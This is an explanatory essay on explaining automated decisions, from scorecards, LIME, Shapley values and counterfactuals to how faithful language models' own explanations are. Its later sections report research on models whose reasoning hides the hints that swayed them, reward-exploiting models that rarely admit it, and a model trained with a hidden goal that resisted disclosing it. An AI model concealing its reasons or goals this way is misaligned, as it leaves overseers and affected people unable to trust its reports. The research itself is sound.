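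A radiologist can test whether such a model would still predict severe arthritis without the bone spur by changing that one value. She can also correct values the model gets wrong. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The independently trained model was the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct, but slightly less accurate than the others with no corrections. So developers should decide before training whether they expect anyone to make corrections.

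A built-in explanation may cover only part of the model, though. In the knee model, *f* was a small neural network. The radiologist could see which concepts it received and test what happened when she changed them, but she couldn't see how it combined them. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a readable tree-based model to imitate *f*, and report competitive accuracy on four datasets. The explanation is built in if a hospital then replaces *f* with the tree. If the hospital keeps *f* and shows doctors the tree, the explanation is post hoc and might not match how *f* works.

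Labels are the main expense. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) says that a task with *m* concepts costs *m* times as much to annotate, and that the same design has spread to language models. There, the language model only answers a fixed list of questions written by a developer, and the developer's rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action.

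### Models trained on examples labeled with reasons

Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *TED*, start from the way a supervisor trains a new loan officer. She shows him past applications, tells him which to refuse, and gives him the reason each time. Their method, Teaching Explanations for Decisions, gives a model the same material. Each past case has features *X*, a decision *Y* and a reason *E* from a fixed list, such as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt". A program then

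1. joins *Y* and *E* into a single label, such as "refuse, too much existing debt";
2. trains any ordinary classifier to predict the joint label from *X*;
3. splits each new prediction back into a decision and a reason.

Hind and colleagues trained a model to choose tic-tac-toe moves and give a reason for each one, which could be to win, to block, to threaten or to fill an empty square. The model gave the right reason for 96.3% of positions, and learning the reasons raised its accuracy on the moves from 96.5% to 97.4%. On about 10,000 home-equity credit applications from the scoring company FICO, a model trained the same way gave the right reason 99.4% of the time.

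The loan result is much less impressive than it looks. FICO's data came without reasons, so the team generated them from two short rules. Those rules predict actual repayment with only 72% accuracy, and the team changed the repayment labels wherever they conflicted with the rules. The model therefore only had to learn two rules. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the model's accuracy may be artificially high, and real loan officers would surely be less consistent than the rules.

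For a court there is a worse problem, which is that nothing makes the reasons faithful. The model learns what a person would say about a case like this one. Hind and colleagues are open about this: TED is meant to replicate the reasoning of a human expert and doesn't probe the model's own. Sheh and Monteath likewise warn that when a neural network learns explanations along with decisions, there is no guarantee that the same operations produce both. A TED reason is built in, since the model outputs it, but it is closer to a justification than to a faithful explanation. (It does have one real advantage for a regulator, who can read the complete list of reasons before the bank refuses anyone.)

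The best time to collect reasons is when someone labels the decisions, because years later that person may have left or forgotten. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019) cites research in which experts often took no longer to give a label with a reason than a label alone. Some labels never had a reason behind them. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) gives the example of asking someone to explain, from a loan application, why the borrower defaulted. An officer who refuses a loan has a reason, but a default is an outcome whose cause perhaps nobody recorded.

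### Local surrogate models

Post hoc methods need no preparation during training. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best known, which only requires that someone can feed inputs to the model and see its outputs.

Suppose a model has classified a message as being about atheism. LIME deletes random words from the message thousands of times and runs the model on every altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which the copies most like the original count most. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses

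$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the opaque model, *g* is the simple stand-in, or surrogate, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate matches the model near the case *x*:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is the list of the words left in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger the closer *z* is to *x*.

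The message classifier was right 94% of the time on test data, but LIME revealed a fault that this score did not show. The classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples. Of those examples, 99% were about atheism.

LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one by an image-recognition network. These timings are from 2016, but they show why a method can be fast enough to explain a decision in a letter to an applicant but too slow to help a driver approaching a cyclist.

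A surrogate is accurate only near the case it was fitted to, and it can use only the features it was given. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of image patches can explain that classification, because the sepia tone covers the whole image. A weighted sum also can't match a model whose behavior changes sharply between very similar cases. Whoever produces the explanation can at least measure how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and report the result to the reader.

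A surrogate for the bank's scorecard, fitted to income and missed payments, would return the original weights, 0.5 and −1.5. Those weights are correct, but they don't show the applicant how much each factor counted against her.

### Shapley values

To work that out, one has to compare her with somebody. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The contribution of feature *i* is

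$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any subset that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's average output when only the features in *S* have this person's values. The bracket is the change that comes from adding feature *i*, and the fractions average that change over every order in which one could add the features.

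Suppose the average applicant has an income of 4 and 0.5 missed payments, and so scores 2 + 2 − 0.75 = 3.25. The refused applicant scored 0.5, which is 2.75 lower. Starting from the average applicant, there are two orders in which to put in her values:

- Income first: the score falls from 3.25 to 2.75, then to 0.5 with her missed payments.
- Missed payments first: the score falls from 3.25 to 1, then to 0.5 with her income.

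Either way, income contributes −0.5 and missed payments contribute −2.25. For any weighted sum of independent features, each contribution can be calculated directly as the weight times the feature's distance from its average, $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. By this measure, missed payments explain more than four fifths of the gap.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up a numerical contribution from each feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall when the model changes to depend on it more. Calculating exact values can take a lot of computation because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. A model with 20 features has about a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the values from samples.

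### Counterfactual search

The applicant may not care how she compares with the average. If she wants to know what would have got her the loan, she needs a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) shows how to find one by turning the usual training procedure around. In training, a computer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model. Here it holds the model fixed and adjusts the applicant's data *x* until it finds the nearest *x′* with the desired output *y′*:

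$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\;\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

In practice the computer solves for *x′* repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to *y′*. The distance *d* adds up the changes to each feature *k*, each divided by how much that feature typically varies:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. This measure favors changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

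For the refused applicant, raising income from 3 to 4 is enough: 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the bank approves her. One missed payment fewer would also do it, with a score of 2. If the MAD is 1 for income and 0.5 for missed payments, the first change has a distance of 1 and the second a distance of 2, so the search returns income. Swap the two MADs and it returns missed payments. (If more than half the applicants had never missed a payment, that MAD would be zero and the designer would have to choose another scale.)

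The Shapley values point to the applicant's missed payments and the nearest counterfactual points to her income, though both are perfectly faithful to the formula. The Shapley values show that missed payments are the main reason she scored so far below average. The counterfactual shows the smallest change that would get her approved. Approval doesn't require an average score, and she was only 0.5 short, so a modest raise would be enough. The nearest change isn't always the most useful one, because she might find it easier to wait until a missed payment drops off her record than to earn another $10,000 a year.

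Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tested their method on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance exam score and race. Even this small network had 941 weights. One student's explanation was that her predicted grade would have been average if she had scored 34.0 on the entrance exam. For each of the two Black students in their examples, the nearest counterfactual also changed the student's race, which showed that race affected the prediction. They stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the model ignored race, because a counterfactual covers only some of what a decision depends on.

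The methods make very different demands on the developer:

| Method | What developers must settle before training | What someone can add later |
|---|---|---|
| Small tree or scorecard | Meaningful features and a limit on size | Any wording, comparison or counterfactual |
| Concept model | The list of concepts, labels for them, and how to train the two parts | Corrections to concepts; a simpler version of the second part |
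| TED | The list of reasons, and a reason for each training case | Different wording for different readers, but no new reasons |
| LIME | Nothing | The whole explanation, from access to the model |
| Shapley values | Nothing | The whole explanation, from access to the model and data on people to compare with |
| Counterfactual search | Nothing | The whole explanation, from access to the model and a measure of distance |

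### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation of a decision implies how the model would respond to other inputs, so one can test it by changing the input a little and running the model again. If the applicant's income rises by 0.1, the surrogate's weight implies that her score will rise by 0.05. If a tester replaces her missed payments with the average number, the score should rise by 2.25. In both cases, the model's score rises by the predicted amount. If the bank had told her that it refused her because of her address, the tester could change the address, see that the score stayed the same, and conclude that the explanation was false.

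Changing a feature slightly to test how much it matters works best when the tester can see the score. Most cases aren't close to the cutoff, so a small change usually leaves a yes-or-no answer the same, even if the feature matters a great deal.

The altered input may also be unlike anything real. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell discuss changes to images that people barely notice but that make a network assign a completely different label. Such a change is a true counterfactual and passes the test, but a person learns almost nothing from it. Another test, "Remove and Retrain", deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and retrains the model without them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model.

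Built-in explanations need testing too. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes models that classify an image from a caption. For test images from the 20 classes that each model most often got wrong, the researchers added one concept typical of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset, so the classifier responds to its captions. But the added concept was a hint about the right answer, and the test can't show whether the original caption described the image correctly.

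Skirzyński and colleagues devised a more thorough test. The first part of a concept model usually outputs a probability for each concept, such as a 70% chance that a picture shows pointed feet. The researchers rounded each probability to yes or no. This changes none of the model's answers about concepts, so if the second part used only those answers, its accuracy should hardly change. For models whose concepts came from automated labeling, accuracy dropped sharply. Correcting the concepts hurt accuracy just as much. In one case, setting every concept to its true value lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

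The second part had learned to use extra information hidden in the exact probabilities, a fault known as leakage. A doctor who read "streaks: yes" would get an unfaithful explanation from a model designed to be understood. When the concepts came from the true rule, or were ones that annotators would list, the models improved more when given the true values than when given their own rounded answers. Using cheap labels can therefore defeat the purpose of the design, which is to make the model understandable.

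### Why post hoc methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use post hoc explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described two explanations of a loan denial, in which one method counted a bankruptcy in favor of the denial and the other counted it against. To measure such conflicts, the researchers compare the *k* most important features in explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$:

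$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Some disagreements arise because the methods are designed to answer different questions, as with the refused applicant. But a single method can also give conflicting explanations if the user changes the point of comparison. If the user compares her with someone who has an income of 8 and one missed payment, perhaps a typical approved customer, the contributions become −2.5 for income and −1.5 for missed payments, so income becomes the main factor. For *k* = 1, the feature agreement between the two sets of Shapley values is zero, although the model is two lines of arithmetic and both calculations are right.

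Correlated features cause a subtler problem. Suppose a model uses only missed payments, but an applicant's postcode predicts them perfectly. To calculate *v(S)* when *S* contains only the postcode, one can average the model's output over applicants with that postcode or over all applicants. The first average gives the postcode half the credit for the prediction, though the model never uses it, while the second gives it none. Lundberg and Lee define their values by the first average, then approximate it by assuming that features are independent. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the first average is difficult to estimate, and software such as SHAP uses the second, which is easier, by default. The second is also more faithful to what the model uses, but a regulator looking for hidden proxies for race might still want the first.

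Other disagreements come from the explanation methods themselves. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's explanations depend on random samples around the input, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, and that with them LIME doesn't recover the Shapley values and its contributions may not add up to the prediction.

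Knowing why two explanations conflict often shows which one to use, but practitioners don't seem to work out the cause. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, and in 86% of the responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do. A bank in a dispute could take advantage of this by choosing whichever method suited it. It would help if explanations always stated the question they answer and the comparison they use, which can be as brief as "compared with the average applicant".

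### Reasons that nobody labeled

A post hoc method can only explain a decision in terms that someone has supplied. For LIME and Shapley values, those terms are the model's inputs, or pieces of them. If a decision was actually based on a combination of thousands of pixels that a radiologist would call a bone spur, the method will highlight the pixels, but the radiologist will have to recognize the spur.

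One way to do better is to use a probe, a small model that learns to predict a concept from the network's internal activity. Koh and colleagues compared probes on an ordinary network with concept models, which are trained to predict the concepts. The ordinary network had kept only part of the information about the concepts. For the X-ray concepts, the typical error was 0.68 with the best probe and 0.53 with the concept models. For bird attributes such as wing color, the probe was wrong 9% of the time and the concept models 3%.

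Skirzyński and colleagues ran a more revealing test in 2026 with pictures of fictional robots, whose type depended partly on whether their feet were pointed or flat. The feet came in ten varieties, but the training data covered only six and labelled them by variety rather than as "pointed" or "flat". In the test, 40% of the robots had feet of an unfamiliar variety. For these robots, the correct answer to every question about their feet was no, so the model had no way to represent whether the feet were pointed. Even with every concept corrected, a standard concept model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. None of the four designs tested made up for the missing concept.

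One of the designs did contain the missing information. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could identify the foot shape from the network's internal activity with 99% accuracy. But a probe trained only on familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, and the network made little use of the information. The researchers therefore needed labels for the cases the original labels had missed in order to recover the concept.

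A network can also represent a concept while barely using it in its decisions, as the robot network did with foot shape. To show that a feature mattered, someone has to change it and see whether the output changes, but Koh and colleagues note that in an ordinary network it is unclear how to change one concept without changing others. Researchers can also search a network for recurring features without labels, but then a person has to work out what each feature means, and it may not correspond to any human concept. A developer can learn a good deal from probing about what a network represents, but that falls short of explaining to an applicant why they were refused.

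### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions people should mostly use understandable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Her central argument is that a post hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, people can't tell whether their own case is one of them.

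An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model that used race could imitate the first one's predictions quite well. The explanation would then be that someone was predicted to be arrested because he is Black, even though the original model might never have used race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias on the basis of such an imitation.

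She also argues that opaque systems lead to errors in how people use them. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see how it works may not know that he has to consider this himself. If people mistype 1% of the 130 or more entries on its form, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates that try to stand in for the whole model, but not to explanations that cover less. "With an income of 4 you would have been approved" is exactly true of the scorecard, and it would be just as true of an opaque model that behaved the same way at that point. Rudin replies that such counterfactuals aren't enough, partly because they don't help anyone combine the model's output with facts outside the database. That is a good objection for a judge or a loan officer, but a weaker one for an applicant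 who only wants to know what to change.

Others think requiring understandable models has too many drawbacks. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell warn that a rule requiring companies to convey a model's internal logic to laypeople could rule out many standard methods, whereas counterfactuals can be produced for almost any model. Ribeiro and colleagues want explanation methods that work on every model, since many of the best models aren't understandable and developers need to compare models. Rudin herself concedes that understandable models take more computation and expert effort, and that companies can find it hard to profit from a formula anyone can copy. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed decision could put someone in prison for years.

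Her case therefore depends on whether a good understandable model exists. She argues that one probably does, because with limited data many different models usually fit about equally well, and a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. This is plausible, but the only way to find out for a particular problem is to look. If several equally accurate models disagree about individuals, the applicant might also have been approved under another model, and a faithful explanation of the bank's scorecard wouldn't cover why the bank chose that one.

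### Whether understandable models lose accuracy

Rudin reports that understandable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on data in tables with meaningful columns, such as loan applications. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to understand the results helped her team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than any choice of algorithm did. In FICO's 2018 competition, which asked entrants to build an opaque credit model and then explain it, understandable models performed as well as the opaque ones.

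The evidence on images is more mixed:

| Task | Understandable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays, typical error (Koh and colleagues) | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Bird species, share wrong (Koh and colleagues) | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| Robots, complete concepts, share right (Skirzyński and colleagues) | 84.5%; 92.0% after corrections | 88% |
| Robots, incomplete concepts, share right (Skirzyński and colleagues) | 77.6%; 85.7% after corrections | 88% |
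| Sudoku boards decided without human help (Skirzyński and colleagues) | 79.8% | 2.6% |

These rows compare a concept model, given perfect corrections, with an ordinary network. The concept model performs better when it has the right concepts and a person to correct them, but worse when its list of concepts is incomplete, even if every answer on the list is right. Corrections from an expert who was right about 80% of the time on each concept produced only 42% of the gain from perfect corrections.

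In the Sudoku test, models had to decide whether completed boards were valid, and to pass a board to a person unless they could meet a target of 99% accuracy. The concept model, the more understandable of the two, did better. It learned to check each row, column and block separately, while the ordinary network had to learn the whole rule at once from 1,000 boards and was almost never confident enough to answer. Sudoku is an ideal case for a concept model, because the 27 concepts are known in advance and together determine the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues expect the result to carry over to tasks like checking that a form is complete, but caution that their figures may overestimate performance on real data.

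A bank whose data has a few dozen meaningful columns should try a scorecard first. A hospital that reads scans has to ask whether its specialists can list the concepts that matter, and whether it can afford to have people label those concepts in the scans. If either answer is no, an opaque model may well be more accurate, and the hospital will have to rely on post hoc explanations and test them.

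## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Unlike a credit model, it can write about its own decisions, which may seem to make LIME or Shapley values unnecessary. Suppose the bank has a language model read each application and decide whether to approve it. The clerk can read its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before giving the decision, and she can later ask it why it refused someone.

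### How a model answers "why?"

When the clerk types "Why did you refuse her?", the following happens:

1. The software takes the conversation so far (the bank's instructions, the application, the refusal) and adds the clerk's question.
2. From that text, the model computes a probability for every word that could come next.
3. The software picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and runs the model again.
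4. It repeats this until the explanation is finished.

At no point does the software look up a reason that the model stored when it refused. Let *x* be the application with the bank's instructions, *r* the reasoning, *d* the decision, *q* the clerk's question and *e* the explanation. Then

$$r \sim P(\cdot \mid x), \qquad d \sim P(\cdot \mid x, r), \qquad e \sim P(\cdot \mid x, r, d, q)$$

where ~ means that the software draws the text on the left from the probabilities that the model computes from the text after the bar. The reasoning *r* comes before the decision and is part of its input, so it can affect the decision. The explanation *e* comes too late for that.

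This causes some problems for explanation on request. The software usually picks words partly at random, so the clerk may get a different explanation if she asks twice. If the software discarded *r* after the decision, the model has to produce *e* without it. If the bank has since switched to a newer model, that model will explain the old one's decision just as fluently.

A language model's explanation of its own decision could contain some trace of how the model reached it, though nothing in the procedure guarantees this. While a model processes each word, it computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations, and its later predictions can draw on them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore slightly overstates its case when it argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection.

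Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example of an explanation that doesn't match how the model reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path computed the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

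Anthropic's suggested reason is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its head without such help. Its account is a good justification, because the school method does give 95, but it isn't a faithful explanation. (People do this too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people gave plausible but false reasons for preferring one item to another.)

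### Experiments with planted hints

Tracing a computation took Anthropic's researchers a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and captured only part of what the model did. Most researchers use a cheaper test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how often its stated reasoning mentions the hint:

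$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning mentions it}}{\text{cases where the hint changed the answer}}$$

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they biased models by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority, and found that the models' written reasoning left out the features that had influenced their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

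Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had almost nothing to do with their size. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint claimed | Share of changed answers where the reasoning mentioned it |
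|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

(In the sixth kind, Young moved the target answer to the top of the list, which rarely changed anything.)

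These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks this is probably because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient and the model may have changed in the meantime. Scoring the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Neither 25% nor 70% therefore measures how faithful language models are in general. But even the best model didn't mention the hint in about a tenth of the cases where it mattered.

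The test also has two flaws, one that can make scores too low and one that can make them too high. First, a model that is unsure may switch to the hinted answer by chance, and the test would then wrongly penalize it for not mentioning the hint. To make this less likely, *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model gets right without the hint, and asks for open-ended answers, which are harder to guess. Second, a model could score 100% by blaming every answer on the hint. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a better standard, under which an explanation should mention a factor *if and only if* it changed the decision. One can measure this by correlating a factor's influence on the decision with its mention in the explanation across many cases.

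Who can read the reasoning also matters. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched for words related to the hint in both the reasoning and the final answer. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer, such words appeared only in the reasoning. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the 819 answers. The true gap may be smaller, because the search terms included ordinary words like "source" and "evaluation", which long reasoning is likely to contain anyway. Still, an applicant who receives only the final answer will probably learn much less than a clerk who can open the reasoning.

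Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which leaves out a hint may only be incomplete, not unfaithful, because any short text has to omit most of what happened inside the model. They found that models mentioned the hint more often when given larger computing budgets, in as much as 90% of cases in some settings. They also showed that a hint can act through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. This is a good objection to calling such reasoning fabricated, but an explanation that omits the deciding factor still fails an applicant whose ethnicity changed the decision, whether it is incomplete or unfaithful.

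### When the answer depends on the written reasoning

Hint tests show what a model's written reasoning leaves out. Another kind of test checks whether the model uses the reasoning it wrote. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning to something false, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the false step hadn't determined it.

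For Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, the false step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases in grade-school math, 22.3% in tests of knowledge and 40.9% in hard reasoning problems. The kind of error differed between the math and the other questions, so Jia and Mu also ran a matched comparison, in which changed numbers led to wrong answers 16 times as often in hard arithmetic as in grade-school math. On easy problems, the model mostly continued as if the error weren't there.

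So the written reasoning matters most when a problem is hard for the model. If that holds for loans, explanations of routine decisions may reveal little about how they were made. A model may need no reasoning to refuse an applicant with no income, so whatever it writes first could have no effect on the decision. The text would have more influence in a difficult case. Even then, as Jia and Mu point out, their test shows only that the text constrains the answer, not that it describes the model's internal computation. The models they tested were also far smaller than the leading ones.

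*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) measures two other properties of a model's reasoning: whether a person can follow it, and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models of the time scored high on both, which is useful to a clerk who wants to check a decision. But an explanation of 36 + 59 by the school method would also get full marks on both, even if the model had added the numbers another way. These scores therefore can't be used to distinguish a faithful explanation from a good justification.

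*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people keep using models' written reasoning to communicate with them and monitor them, but not treat it as an explanation without further checks. This recommendation seems right given these results.

### Do a model's explanations help predict its behavior?

One such check is to see whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make and explain decisions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted each decision for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

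$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for instance, the score is 0.05/0.20 = 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained real information. These explanations also helped more than those from other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger.

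However, for 5–15% of the explanations, all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues take a model's advantage over other models as a sign that it has privileged access to its own workings. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested that idea more directly. They looked for odd behavior in ordinary use and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

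The researchers then trained models to predict, when asked afterwards, whether such an edit would change their behavior. The training worked, and it carried over to planted hints that the models hadn't trained on. But a different model trained on the same data about the first one predicted the first model's behavior just as well.

The two results are compatible. A model that tends to treat age as important in heart disease will probably do so both when it decides and when it explains. Its explanation would then be better than an outsider's, although it never examined its own computation, and an outsider who had studied its behavior could catch up. (Karvonen and colleagues ran this comparison only on two models with 8 billion parameters, so larger ones could differ.)

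A bank can edit the application and run the model again to see whether the decision changes, so it hardly matters to the bank which account is right. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of fully investigating one behavior, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at about $1–2. That is too much for every routine decision but trivial for a contested loan.

### Can models report their internal states?

To test whether a model can observe its own processing at all, researchers need to know what is happening inside it, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added a known pattern to a Claude model's activations. To get a pattern for "all caps", he recorded the model's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted those on a comparison text. He then added this pattern during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected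 thought.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They reported it before writing anything that could have revealed it. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the internal state, without relying on the model's earlier output. He also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just output the injected word, but his evidence for this condition is only indirect.

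In another experiment relevant to explanation on request, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model normally called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the transcript.

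*Latent Introspection* (2026) supports this with a stricter design. The researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking the models about it, so the transcript was identical with and without the injection. The models' answers still contained information about which concept had been injected.

This is evidence against the claim that models have no access to their own processing, but the access is poor. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites findings that models detect an injection far more reliably than they identify the injected concept, and that injections can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that process images sometimes reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture. Lindsey himself writes that failures remain the norm. Even if a model correctly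 reports that "debt" was active while it read an application, this wouldn't show that debt led to the refusal.

### What training does to readable reasoning

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. This reward does not depend directly on whether the reasoning is readable or faithful. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Its chains of thought mixed languages and were hard to read.

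Training of this kind can still improve faithfulness, but Chen and colleagues found that the gains were modest and soon leveled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In Jia and Mu's experiments, a model trained for reasoning was also less likely to reach a wrong answer because of a planted error. This makes the model more reliable, but it also makes any given written step a weaker predictor of the answer.

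Training can also affect what a model reveals when asked. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, and that was reluctant to disclose the goal when asked directly. Explanations requested from such a model would be least reliable about the decisions an investigator most needed to understand.

Developers can instead reward the explanation itself. The method in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* compares a model's decisions with and without an added factor, and rewards it for mentioning the factor only when the decision changed. This is much safer than rewarding explanations that people find convincing, but developers have to think of the factors to test. Karvonen and colleagues also found that training on free-form explanations worked less well than training on yes-or-no predictions. The resulting explanations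 helped weak predicting models but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Explaining what an agent did

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending email or changing records. Here the thing to explain is often an action, and its causes may be spread over many steps. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a passenger's reservation. She may want to know who allowed it to, where it got her reservation number, and which instruction or document led it to cancel. The agent's own answer would again be a new prediction from the conversation. Other evidence is better, but it differs for each question:

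| Question | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who allowed it? | The recorded permission and any human approval | Why the agent chose this action among those it was allowed |
| Where did the number come from? | A match with an earlier message or tool result | The real source, if the number appears in several places |
| What led it to cancel? | A rerun without the suspected instruction or document | Causes that can stand in for each other |

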